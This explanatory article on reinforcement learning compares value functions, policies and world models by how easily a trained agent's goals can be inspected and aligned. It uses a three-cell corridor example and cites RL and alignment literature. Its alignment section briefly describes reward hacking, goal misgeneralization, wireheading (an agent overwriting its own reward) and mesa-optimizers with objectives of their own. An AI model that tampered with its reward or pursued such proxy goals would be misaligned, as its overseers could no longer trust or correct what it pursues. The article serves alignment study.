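# Learned value functions and learned policies: which are easier to inspect and align

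## What policies, value functions and world models are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. Such agents play Go and Atari games, control robots and trade on financial markets, and developers use the same methods to fine-tune language models. An agent can learn a policy (a rule for choosing actions), a value function (a prediction of future reward), a world model (a prediction of what each action will do), or some mixture. Engineers mostly choose among these by how fast and how stably each one trains, but the choice also affects how easily someone can find out what a trained agent is pursuing and change that if it is wrong.

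A policy only maps situations to actions, while a value function gives every situation a number, in units of reward. Value functions therefore seem easier to inspect and align, since their numbers could be read as a list of what the agent wants. Whether that reading is accurate depends on where the numbers come from, which this section explains step by step.

### States, actions and reward

At each step the agent observes a state, which is the information it has about its surroundings, and takes an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and enters a new state. The reward function is the rule that produces this number, and a designer usually has to write it. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) propose the "reward hypothesis", that any goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected sum of rewards. Murphy (2024), in a long survey also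 titled *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes, which seems fair.

Most of what follows uses one small example, a corridor of three cells in a row: cell 1, cell 2 and the goal. The agent can step left or right. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run through the task), and every other move gives 0. Cell 1 has a wall on its left, so stepping left from there leaves the agent in place.

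What the agent tries to maximize is the return, the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The designer picks the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in cell 1 and walks right twice collects rewards of 0 and then 1, for a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If it bumps into the wall first and then walks right twice, the reward of 1 comes one step later and the return is 0.81.

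### Value functions

A policy, usually written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The value function V is the return to expect from a state if the agent follows that policy from there on, and Q is the return to expect if it first takes a particular action and then follows the policy:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$$

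The subscript π matters because a state's value depends on the agent's policy. If the corridor agent flips a coin at every step, cell 2 is worth about 0.79 and cell 1 about 0.65. If it always walks right, the same cells are worth 1 and 0.9, even though the corridor and the reward function are identical.

For the best possible policy, marked with a star, the values satisfy the Bellman equation, which ties the value of an action to the values available one step later:

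$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Here R(s,a) is the expected reward for the action and s′ is the next state. The equation has only one solution for the corridor, which one can find by hand by working back from the end. Stepping right from cell 2 earns 1 and no further reward can follow, so Q(2,right) = 1. Stepping right from cell 1 earns nothing but leads to cell 2, where the best action is worth 1, so Q(1,right) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Stepping left from either cell earns nothing and puts the agent in cell 1, where the best action is worth 0.9, so Q(2,left) = Q(1,left) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

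The Q-values also depend on the discount factor, γ. With γ = 0, only Q(2,right) would be above zero. With γ = 1, all four values would equal 1, because the agent can always reach the goal eventually. The agent then couldn't use the table to choose which way to walk. Murphy makes the same point with a slightly longer corridor.

An agent that has Q can act by taking the available action with the highest value in the current state. An agent that works this way is called value-based. The best-known example is DQN, or deep Q-network, which stores Q in a neural network. An agent that has only V also needs to know which state each action leads to. For example, if cell 2 is worth 1 and cell 1 is worth 0.9, the agent needs to know which action leads to cell 2 before it can use those values to choose.

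Most agents can't solve the Bellman equation directly, because nobody has given them the rules of the environment. They learn from samples instead, typically by temporal-difference (TD) learning. Sutton and Barto explain the idea with a drive home from work. You leave the office expecting to be home in 30 minutes, hit a traffic jam, and after 25 minutes reckon that you have another 25 to go. There is no need to wait until you are home to conclude that 30 was too low; you can shift the estimate towards 50 right there in the traffic. In symbols, after a step from s to s′ with reward r,

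$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,\big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big]$$

where η is the step size and the bracket is the TD error, the gap between the old prediction and a slightly better-informed one. The version for Q, known as Q-learning, is the same with the best next action filled in:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Suppose the corridor agent starts with every Q-value at 0 and uses η = 0.5. It steps right from cell 2 and gets the reward. The episode is over, so the target is 1, and Q(2,right) moves from 0 to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. In the next episode it steps right from cell 1. The reward is 0, but the best Q-value in cell 2 is now 0.5, so the target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and Q(1,right) moves from 0 to 0.225. Cell 1 now has a positive Q-value even though no move from it has earned a reward. If the agent keeps trying every action for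 enough episodes, the table settles at 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.81.

Learning one guess from another in this way has a consequence for anyone who wants to read the numbers later: they depend on the learning method as well as on experience. Sutton and Barto give a neat case with two states, A and B, and no discounting. In one episode the process goes from A to B without reward and then ends without reward. Seven more episodes start in B and end at once, six of them with a reward of 1. Everyone will agree that B is worth 3/4. But what about A? Averaging the returns that actually followed A gives 0, since the single visit to A earned nothing. TD learning, run repeatedly over the same eight episodes, gives 3/4, since A led to B. (They prefer the TD answer, because it should predict future episodes better if the next state really depends only on the current one.)

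In environments much larger than a corridor, a neural network replaces the table and produces values even for states the agent has never visited. TD learning with a table converges to the right values under mild conditions, but Murphy warns that it may diverge with a neural network.

### Policies, actors and critics

The alternative is to skip the values and adjust the policy itself. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) draws the line here: value-based methods define the policy implicitly, through the value function, while policy optimization represents it explicitly and tunes its parameters for more reward. A policy-gradient agent does this by making better-rewarded actions more likely. The measure of "better" is the advantage,

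$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

which is how much more return an action brings than the policy's average in that state. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, give the gradient of the expected return J in this form, where θ stands for the policy's parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\, A(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The term ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. The advantage sets how far to move, and a negative advantage reverses the direction.

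In the corridor example, the policy keeps two numbers for each cell, a preference for left and a preference for right. A softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. All preferences start at 0, so the agent is equally likely to step left or right, and cell 2 has a value of 0.79, as computed above. Suppose the agent starts an episode in cell 2, steps right and receives a reward of 1. The advantage is 1 − 0.79 = 0.21. The update adds η × 0.21 × (1 − 0.5) to the preference for right and subtracts η × 0.21 × 0.5 from the preference for left. With η = 1, the preferences become 0.105 and −0.105, and the probability of stepping right rises from 0.50 to about 0.55.

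Unlike Q-values, those preferences can't be right or wrong about anything outside the agent. Sutton and Barto point out that such a preference "has no interpretation in terms of reward". Adding 1,000 to every preference in a state leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. Adding 1,000 to every Q-value in a state also leaves behaviour unchanged, but it makes those Q-values wrong, since no return in the corridor exceeds 1.

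In practice, the 0.79 comes from a learned value function. An actor-critic agent learns both a policy, called the actor, and a value function, called the critic, and uses the critic to improve the actor. In the simplest version, the agent computes the TD error δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) after each step and uses it to update both parts. It treats δ as an estimate of the advantage when updating the actor, and it moves the critic's prediction by ηδ. In the step just described, δ is 0.21, so with η = 0.5 the critic's value for cell 2 rises from 0.79 to 0.895. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy-gradient method, follows the same pattern but limits how much each round of updates can change the policy. The actor and critic may share a network or have separate ones. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) found in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations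 in Reinforcement Learning* that separate networks pick up different information about the environment.

How accurate the critic must be depends on how training uses it. If the agent waits until the end of the episode and subtracts the critic's prediction from the actual return, the prediction serves only as a baseline. Any baseline that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged, and a good one makes the updates less noisy, so a sound policy can develop alongside a poor critic. If the agent instead uses the one-step TD error, V(s′) replaces all the later rewards, and the critic's errors affect the policy. Many systems combine the two methods, so it is hard to say in general how much we can infer about an actor from its critic's errors.

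### World models

A world model predicts the next state, and often the reward, for a given state and action. For the corridor, it is a table of four entries, such as "right from cell 1 leads to cell 2, reward 0". An agent can plan by trying out actions in the model before taking any. Of the four two-step plans from cell 1, right-then-right has a predicted return of 0.9 and the others have 0, so the agent steps right, checks which cell it is in, and plans again. Here, a "model-based agent" is one that chooses its actions by evaluating such predictions.

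The number of possible futures grows exponentially with the length of the plan, so planners usually look a few steps ahead and use a learned value function to estimate the value of what follows. An agent looking one step ahead from cell 1 would compare 0 + 0.9 × V(2) = 0.9 for right with 0 + 0.9 × V(1) = 0.81 for left. MuZero, a system that plays Go, chess and Atari games, learns a model that predicts rewards, values and good moves, and searches through the model's predictions at every turn. Dreamer instead uses its world model to generate imaginary experience, trains an actor and a critic on that experience, and then uses the actor to choose moves. Murphy calls MuZero's approach decision-time planning and Dreamer's background planning, and notes that with decision-time planning one can train the model on data without rewards and then plan for any reward function.

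After training, the corridor looks like this to the different kinds of learner:

| What the agent has learned | Cell 1, left | Cell 1, right | Cell 2, left | Cell 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-values (γ = 0.9) | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Policy (probability) | near 0 | near 1 | near 0 | near 1 |
| World model | cell 1, reward 0 | cell 2, reward 0 | cell 1, reward 0 | goal, reward 1 |

All three produce the same walk. The Q-values also reflect the distance to the reward, and someone who knows γ and the corridor's layout can calculate the rewards from them. The policy's probabilities would be the same for any γ strictly between 0 and 1. The world model predicts the reward explicitly, but without those predictions it is only a map of the corridor, with no information about the goal.

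### A value function is not a statement of values

The word "value" is confusing here because a value function is a forecast, while a person's values are what they care about. Sutton and Barto call values "predictions of rewards" and treat them as secondary to the rewards.

A state can have a high value without being desirable. In the drive-home example from *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, the "reward" is the number of minutes that pass, so the states furthest from home have the highest value, even though the commuter wants to get home. This is harmless because the example is only about prediction. The book also applies TD learning to a random walk along five cells, which moves left or right by chance and gives a reward of 1 if it ends on the right. The walk has a value function even though nothing in it chooses actions. The true values of the cells, from left to right, are 1/6,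 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6.

A value function's outputs are evidence of what an agent is pursuing only when something uses them to choose actions, as a value-based agent does. Even then, a high value means only that training led the agent to predict a lot of reward from that state onward. The prediction may be wrong, and it may be high because of what the state leads to rather than anything in the state itself. Cell 1, for example, has a value of 0.9 even though it is empty. An agent can also head for the goal every time without having a value function, as can happen when it is trained by policy gradient without a critic.

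### What "inspect" and "align" mean

From here on, inspecting an agent means finding out what its behaviour is directed at. Aligning it means directing its behaviour at what we intend, and keeping it so in new situations. Success at the training task may not show what the agent is pursuing. An agent that always walks right in the corridor could be heading for the goal, heading for the right-hand end, or moving away from the wall, and all of these earn full reward. A proxy goal is something that correlated with reward in training and that the agent pursues instead of reward.

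Sometimes an agent fails because it maximizes a reward function that the designer specified badly. Murphy calls this reward hacking. Sutton and Barto warn, for example, that a chess agent rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces but lose the game. Two other failures can occur even when the reward function is exactly what the designer intended.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues a wrong goal in a new situation, even though its training reward was correct. An agent whose proxy goal was the right-hand end of the corridor would still walk straight there if somebody moved the goal to the left-hand end.

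Wireheading, also called reward tampering, is gaining reward by interfering with how the reward is computed or observed. A corridor agent that could write to the memory holding its reward might put a 1 there at every step and never move.

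## How to find the part of an agent that chooses its actions

A trained agent often consists of several networks, some of which may no longer affect what it does. PPO's critic, for example, helps train the actor, but a developer can delete it after training and the agent will act exactly as before. A goal inferred from the critic may therefore not match the agent's behaviour. So the first step of an inspection is to find out which parts the agent still uses when it acts.

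### Which parts still matter after training

The quickest way to find the part of an agent that chooses its actions is to read the code that turns an observation into an action. In DQN, this code takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the value function alone determines the choice. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, has only a policy, with no value function to read.

TD3 and SAC are actor-critic methods that engineers often use for robots. A robot's actions are continuous quantities such as the force at a joint, so the program can't list every action and compare Q-values. These methods train an actor to find high-value actions instead. Leaving out some refinements, training looks for the actor parameters θ that solve

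$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_s\big[Q(s, \pi_\theta(s))\big]$$

When an actor is trained to maximize a critic's Q-values, each update works out which small change to the action would raise Q and shifts the actor's output that way. The critic influences the actor much more directly than in PPO, where it only helps to estimate how well an action turned out. After training, the actor chooses actions without the critic, so correcting an error in the critic won't fix an actor that has already learned to exploit it.

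AlphaZero and MuZero use both a learned value function and a learned policy to choose moves. They do this through Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures from the current position. Each simulation moves down the tree, favouring moves that have led to high values so far, that the policy recommends and that the search has seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the position's value and recommends moves, and the search passes the value back up the branch. After a fixed number of simulations, the agent picks its move according to how often the search visited each one. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main difference between the two systems is that AlphaZero has a perfect simulator of the game's rules, while MuZero searches with a model it has learned.

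| Agent | What picks the action | Role of the other learned parts | Test, with learning switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Q-network | None | Swap the two highest Q-values; the action should change |
| REINFORCE | Policy | None | Swap the probabilities of two actions; behaviour should change |
| PPO | Actor | Critic helped to train the actor | Replace the critic's output with a constant; nothing should change |
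| TD3, SAC | Actor | Critic was the actor's training target | Remove the critic; nothing should change. Alter the actor; actions should change |
| AlphaZero | Search, using policy, value and the given rules | None | Play from the policy alone, then search with a constant value, then with a uniform policy |
| MuZero | Search, using policy, value and a learned model | None | As for AlphaZero, then replace the learned model with the real environment |

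The corridor from the previous section shows why learning has to be off. The DQN agent has Q-values of 0.81 for stepping left from cell 1 and 0.9 for stepping right. If we raise the value for stepping left to 0.95, the agent will bump into the wall forever. If we instead set the critic's value for cell 1 to 100 in an actor-critic agent, the agent still walks to the goal with learning off. With learning on, its next step right from cell 1 produces a TD error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 100 = −99.1, and the update makes stepping right much less likely. So if an agent keeps learning after release, its critic still affects its behavior, even though the critic never picks an action.

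A test that alters Q-values has to change which action ranks highest, because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state does not affect the choice. If the actor and critic share layers, damaging those layers will change behaviour whether or not the agent uses the critic's output to choose actions, so the test should replace only that output. The algorithm's name may also be misleading, because a developer can keep a SAC agent's critic and use it to choose among several actions that the actor generates.

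### Taking MuZero apart

If an agent uses all its parts, the next step is to measure how much each one contributes. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues did this for MuZero in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), using eight tasks that included Ms. Pacman, 9x9 Go and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They trained versions that used search for different purposes and scored them on a scale from 0% (an untrained policy) to 100% (full MuZero).

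A version that looked only one step ahead reached a median of 46.7%. Using deep search only to compute training targets gave 68.5%, and using it only to choose actions during training gave 66.7%. Using it for both, but not searching after training, gave 90.3%. In most of these tasks, search mattered mainly for training the policy, which then performed well without it. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced MuZero, also reports that search outperformed the policy alone in Ms. Pacman throughout training.

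These results are scores, and an agent can keep 90% of its score while choosing different actions in the few situations an inspector cares about. Comparing the actions in each state, including unfamiliar ones, would be better. When Hamrick and colleagues tested agents in new Minipacman mazes, search with an accurate simulator most helped the agents that had trained on the fewest mazes, though it never made up for the lack of direct training on the new mazes.

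They also replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the policy's recommendations. Performance collapsed, even when they swapped the learned model for a perfect simulator, which left the value function as the only learned part in use. In Sokoban, five steps of this search are enough to try all five moves once and take the one with the highest value. The agent did far worse that way than by following its policy without search. They suggest this is probably because the value function makes large errors on actions the policy rarely takes.

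Feeding unusual situations to MuZero's value network is a poor way to learn MuZero's goal. The network will return a value for any situation, but its values are most reliable in situations the policy already tends to reach.

### What a part acts for

Removing a part of an agent shows whether that part affects the agent's actions, but not what the part is directed at. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes a test for the latter. An experimenter changes how something in the world works and checks whether the agent's policy adapts, then repeats the change with that thing cut off from its consequences. If the policy still adapts, the agent values the thing for its own sake.

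Their example is a mouse that moves to find cheese and sometimes slips. The mouse changes its decisions when the chance of slipping changes, but it stops doing so when its position no longer affects whether it finds cheese. This shows that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

In an actor-critic agent that makes a single decision, the test shows that the actor adapts to changes in the critic. If the critic stays fixed, however, the actor does not adapt to changes in what its own actions do to the world. The critic does adapt to those changes, but only to keep its predictions accurate. Neither part is maximizing reward, yet together they pursue it. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) reconcile these results in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* by proving that a simpler model with one reward-maximizing agent correctly predicts what the pair will do, including after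 the interventions that the simpler model covers. The proof is only for the one-decision case, but it gives reason to worry that inspecting an actor and a critic separately and adding up the results would miss the goal they pursue together.

The test also requires an agent that can adapt to each change, and most trained networks must be retrained to do so. The test therefore identifies the goal of the agent and its training process combined. The network alone, with its weights frozen, might pursue a different goal in a new situation.

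### Byrnes's agent with editable desires

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that might work like the brain, draws the same line between an agent and the process that trains it. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), he considers agents that learn a world model, learn to predict both immediate reward and longer-term value, and take the actions that these predictions favour. The programmer writes the world model and the value function as separate parts, so we know where the value function is in the computer's memory, though we may have no idea how to interpret it. We also know that the agent plans, because the programmer built that in. In a model-free agent, which has no built-in world model, the network may or may not learn to plan, and if it does, the goal it plans for may or may not match the reward.

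PlaNet, an agent that plans from camera images, is about as clear a case as one could ask for. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe how it works. PlaNet generates many possible action sequences, predicts the outcome of each with one learned model, and adds up the reward that a second learned model predicts for that outcome. It has no policy network to complicate matters. If the reward model has learned to recognize particular outcomes reliably, they would count those outcomes as PlaNet's goals. (They add that nobody knows exactly which representations PlaNet learned.)

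Separate parts also make failures easier to diagnose. A better world model should help if PlaNet fails because it mispredicts what its actions will do. But if its reward model gives high scores to the wrong outcomes, a better world model could make things worse, as Ngo and colleagues point out, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more competently.

To explain how such an agent gets its goals, Byrnes imagines a "little demon" that edits the desires of an agent that starts with none. The desires stand for the learned value function and reward predictions, and the demon stands for the learning algorithm. The demon compares the reward with how strongly the agent desires whatever is happening, then changes the desires to shrink any gap. If the agent has 10 points of desire for an event that brings a reward of −5, with a step size of 0.5 and no further reward to come, the TD rule from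 the previous section moves the desire to 10 + 0.5 × (−5 − 10) = 2.5.

The demon understands nothing about the world, so it can't tell which feature of a situation earned the reward. It adjusts the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. The agent and the demon together form a system that maximizes reward, but the agent by itself acts on its current desires.

### Why utility is still not reward

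In *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), Vladimir Mikulik argues that the goal a trained agent pursues can differ from the reward that shaped it, because the policy doesn't use the reward when it picks an action. The reward only changes the policy afterwards, so at best the policy has learned some internal stand-in for it.

In Mikulik's example, an agent earns reward for reaching the exit of a maze, where the exit door is always red. We then freeze the agent and put it in mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects. It might go to the door, blunder into walls, or go competently to the red objects, which would suggest it has learned to pursue red things. The reward during training would have been the same in all three cases.

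Mikulik had agents in mind whose goals are somewhere inside a policy, but Byrnes argues that the slogan also holds for a model-based agent with its own value function. Such an agent can't ask the real reward function about a plan it is considering. It can only use its learned predictions, and several different desires may predict the training rewards equally well. The first good predictor tends to stay, because accurate predictions leave the demon with no errors to correct. A child who learns that eating candy brings reward may later learn that certain brain signals predict the same reward, but that knowledge alone won't make the child want the signals. (An agent could still come to want its own reward signal, either as one desire among many or as its only one.)

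Byrnes doesn't present any of this as a safe design. The desires refer to concepts in the agent's world model, which would probably be "a big mess of unlabeled items referencing each other", so we would have to interpret the world model before we could read the value function. The desires also needn't be consistent. The agent may find a plan attractive or unattractive depending on how it thinks about it, so the plan may have no single value to read off.

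The essay *Human preferences as RL critic values* takes a more hopeful view, arguing that if a critic governs most of what a brain-like AI does, aligning the critic should be simpler than understanding the tangle of habits and representations in everything else. The conditional claim seems right, but how much a critic governs varies between agents. It completely governs what DQN does, but has no role in a PPO agent's choices after training. It influences MuZero's search, but in most of the tasks that Hamrick and colleagues tried, MuZero could do nearly as well without searching. In a new version of the Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety, Byrnes describes the brain's algorithm as a "yet-to-be-invented variation" on model-based reinforcement learning, so nobody can run the test on it yet.

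### Goals outside the value function

Even when a value function helps to choose actions, other parts of the agent may hold some of the goal. MuZero's policy determines which moves the search tries first, and with a limited number of simulations, the search may never try a move to which the policy assigns a very low probability. The agent could then consistently avoid an outcome that its value function would score highly, and someone who read only the value function would predict the opposite behaviour.

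MuZero's world model also depends on the reward it was trained with. As Hamrick and colleagues explain, it isn't trained to predict what the agent will see. It learns only by predicting rewards, values and the moves that search recommends, so nothing in training directly pushes it to represent anything that doesn't affect them. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare such models to the mental map of someone driving through a familiar town, who leaves out the bike paths because a car can't use them. The map is fine for driving, but you couldn't use it to tell whether the driver cares about cyclists. If a side effect never affected reward in training, MuZero's model may leave it out, and then the value function can't score it.

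The goal may also belong to a planner that emerged in training without anyone designing it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a trained network a mesa-optimizer if it searches through possible plans according to an objective of its own. The training algorithm that produced it is the base optimizer, and inner alignment is the problem of matching the network's objective to the one it was trained on. The usual comparison is with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, although people pursue things like friendship and status that used to go along with leaving descendants.

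A network labeled a policy may still plan internally. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports plans for future moves inside a Sokoban network trained without a built-in planner. This kind of mesa-optimization could also happen inside one of MuZero's networks, though a network that already has a search around it may gain less from learning to plan. Turning off the search wouldn't show whether it has happened. If MuZero still solves Sokoban puzzles from its policy alone, the policy may have memorized good habits from the search or may be doing some planning of its own, and the score would be the same in both cases.

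How much an inspector could find depends partly on how "mesa-optimizer" is defined. If a mesa-optimizer must literally search through plans, then the network should contain an objective that the search uses, and an inspector could look for it. Mikulik, who co-wrote the mesa-optimization paper, treats "optimiser" more as a metaphor for being goal-directed. A network can be goal-directed in that looser sense without containing a separate objective.

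### The form of a goal and its meaning

Even if we find the numbers an agent uses to choose its actions, they may not mean what they appear to mean. Abel and Ho borrow a distinction from linguistics, where "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" have different forms but the same meaning. In their account, rewards and values are the form of a goal, and its meaning is a preference over policies, which is how the agent ranks different ways of behaving. On this view, a value of 4.3 means nothing by itself. If we multiply every reward in the corridor by 10, all the Q-values become ten times larger, but the ranking of policies stays the same, and so does the goal.

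A less obvious way to change the form and keep the meaning is potential-based shaping, which gives the agent extra reward for progress. The designer assigns a number Φ, the potential, to each state and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the corridor, let Φ be 0.5 for cell 2 and 0 for cell 1 and the goal. Stepping right from cell 1 now earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, stepping back from cell 2 costs 0.5, and entering the goal earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The Q-values become:

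| Reward function | Cell 1, left | Cell 1, right | Cell 2, left | Cell 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Shaped | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.5 |

The agent still walks right from both cells, but its best value is now 0.9 in cell 1 and 0.5 in cell 2. Anyone who read state values as the agent's preferences would conclude that it prefers cell 1, though under the original reward they would have concluded that it prefers cell 2.

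Without the penalty for stepping back, the agent could walk back and forth between the cells and repeatedly collect the 0.45 bonus for stepping right from cell 1. Doing this is worth about 2.37 from cell 1, compared with 1.35 for collecting the bonus once and going to the goal, so the agent would never finish. Dropping the penalty therefore gives the agent a different objective, even though the change looks as harmless as the first one.

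Some preferences over behaviour can't be expressed as a reward function. Abel and Ho describe a theorem they proved with colleagues in 2021 about reward functions that depend only on the current situation and not on the agent's history. For any finite environment, there is some way of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones such that no reward function of this kind gives every acceptable policy a higher value from the starting state than every unacceptable one.

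Suppose the agent starts in cell 1 of the corridor, and we accept only the policy that steps left in cell 1 and would step right in cell 2. We therefore reject the policy that steps left in both cells. Neither policy ever leaves cell 1, so they collect the same rewards and have the same value from cell 1, whatever the reward function is. A table of actions can record the difference between them. To learn what the agent would do in cell 2, an inspector has to look at the policy or put the agent there and watch.

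## How to work back from what was learned to a goal

After finding the part of an agent that chooses its actions, an inspector can ask which reward function that part would be optimal for. Recovering the reward function from exact Q-values takes only subtraction. It is harder to recover from a policy, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Researchers have studied this problem since the 1990s under the name inverse reinforcement learning, and their theorems show fairly precisely what can be recovered.

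### Recovering the reward from Q-values

Rearranging the Bellman equation gives the reward:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

The corridor's whole reward function can be recovered from its four Q-values. Stepping right from cell 2 ends the episode, so the reward equals the Q-value, which is 1. Stepping right from cell 1 leads to cell 2, where the best Q-value is 1, so the reward is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Both left actions put the agent in cell 1, where the best Q-value is 0.9, so each has a reward of 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.

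Now suppose the designer had offered no prize and instead charged the agent 1 for every step, including the last one.

| Reward function | Cell 1, left | Cell 1, right | Cell 2, left | Cell 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize of 1 at the goal | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Charge of 1 per step | −2.71 | −1.9 | −2.71 | −1 |

Always going right is the best policy under both rewards, so someone who watched the agent or read its policy couldn't tell whether it was after the prize or just trying to get out. The Q-values differ between the two goals, and the formula gives −1 for every action in the bottom row (for example, −2.71 − 0.9 × (−1.9) = −1).

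The difference matters when the corridor changes, for example if cell 1 gains a door that ends the episode without a prize. Under the prize reward, the door is worth 0 and walking on to the goal is worth 0.9, so the agent should walk on. Under the per-step charge, the door is worth −1 and walking on is worth −1.9, so the agent should leave by the door.

### How far to trust the recovered reward

The formula needs the right γ and the right dynamics, meaning where each action leads and how often. If we wrongly assume that γ is 0.8 in the corridor, we get a reward of 0.1 for stepping right from cell 1 and 0.09 for each step left, as if the agent were rewarded just for moving. A developer can look up γ in the training code, but the dynamics are harder to obtain for anything much larger than the corridor.

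A more awkward problem is that the formula turns any table of numbers into a reward function. *IQ-Learn* (2021), a method for imitating experts, relies on the closely related fact that, for a fixed policy, every Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function. Take the corridor agent just after its first two updates, when Q(2,right) was 0.5, Q(1,right) was 0.225 and the other two values were 0. The formula gives a reward of 0.5 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 0.225 for stepping right from cell 1 and a penalty of about 0.2 for each step left. The real task has no penalties for moving. They appear only because the agent hasn't finished learning, yet its Q-values are exactly optimal for the made-up reward, so the mistake can't be detected from the table alone. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) likewise notes that the rewards IQ-Learn recovers fit their Q-function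 by construction and needn't be the true ones.

The gap between the real reward and the recovered one is the expected TD error, which training is meant to shrink. So in familiar situations, applying the formula to a well-trained Q-network will mostly recover the reward function the developer already has. The formula could reveal something new in unfamiliar situations, but the network's values are least reliable there.

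The subtraction also magnifies errors. Suppose every Q-value is within ε of the right one. Then the best Q-value in the next state is also within ε of the right one, and the recovered reward R̂ can be off by ε from the first term and γε from the second:

$$|\hat R(s,a) - R(s,a)| \le (1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon$$

With γ = 0.99, an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step has values near 100. A 1% error in those values is an error of 1, which can become an error of 1.99 in the recovered reward. A true reward of 1 could then be recovered as anything from −0.99 to 2.99.

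That is the worst case, where the two errors have opposite signs. If the network overestimated every value by 1, the errors would nearly cancel, leaving an error of 0.01. Real networks are presumably somewhere in between. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) trains a reward network on differences of this kind, clipping the extreme ones and rescaling the rest to keep training stable.

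A PPO-style critic gives away less, because it predicts V for the current policy and has no separate numbers for actions. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state leaves only an average:

$$V_\pi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[V_\pi(s')] = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,R(s,a)$$

For the corridor agent that flips a coin, V is about 0.79 in cell 2 and 0.65 in cell 1, and the average reward in cell 2 comes out at 0.5. The truth is 1 for right and 0 for left, but 0.5 for each would fit equally well. Once the agent always walks right, its critic carries no information about stepping left. A penalty of 50 for stepping left from cell 2 would not change the critic's values at all. (If we know that reward depends only on the state, the average is the reward and the problem goes away.)

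### What a policy's probabilities reveal

A policy that always takes the highest-valued action reveals which action that is, but *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that it doesn't reveal how much worse the others are. A stochastic policy can reveal more if its action probabilities depend on the values in a known way.

Some training methods, including SAC, produce this kind of policy by paying the agent a bonus for unpredictability. The agent maximizes reward plus τ times the entropy of its choices, where entropy measures how random they are and the temperature τ sets the size of the bonus. In each state it picks the probabilities that maximize

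$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\big[Q(s,a) - \tau \log \pi(a|s)\big]$$

At the maximum, the agent can't gain by moving a little probability from one action to another. This requires Q(s,a) − τ log π(a|s) to be the same number for every action. Call that number V(s), and rearrange:

$$\log \pi(a|s) = \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\tau}$$

Q and V here are "soft" values, which include the entropy bonuses the agent expects to collect later. The action probabilities must add up to 1, so V(s) equals τ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/τ).

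V cancels when we compare two actions in the same state, so τ times the difference in their log-probabilities equals the difference in their Q-values. For simplicity, suppose the corridor agent applies a softmax to its ordinary Q-values with τ = 0.1. It steps right 87% of the time in cell 2 and 71% of the time in cell 1. These probabilities imply that the Q-value of stepping left is lower than that of stepping right by 0.19 in cell 2 and 0.09 in cell 1. The agent steps right less often in cell 1 because stepping left there lowers its expected return by less.

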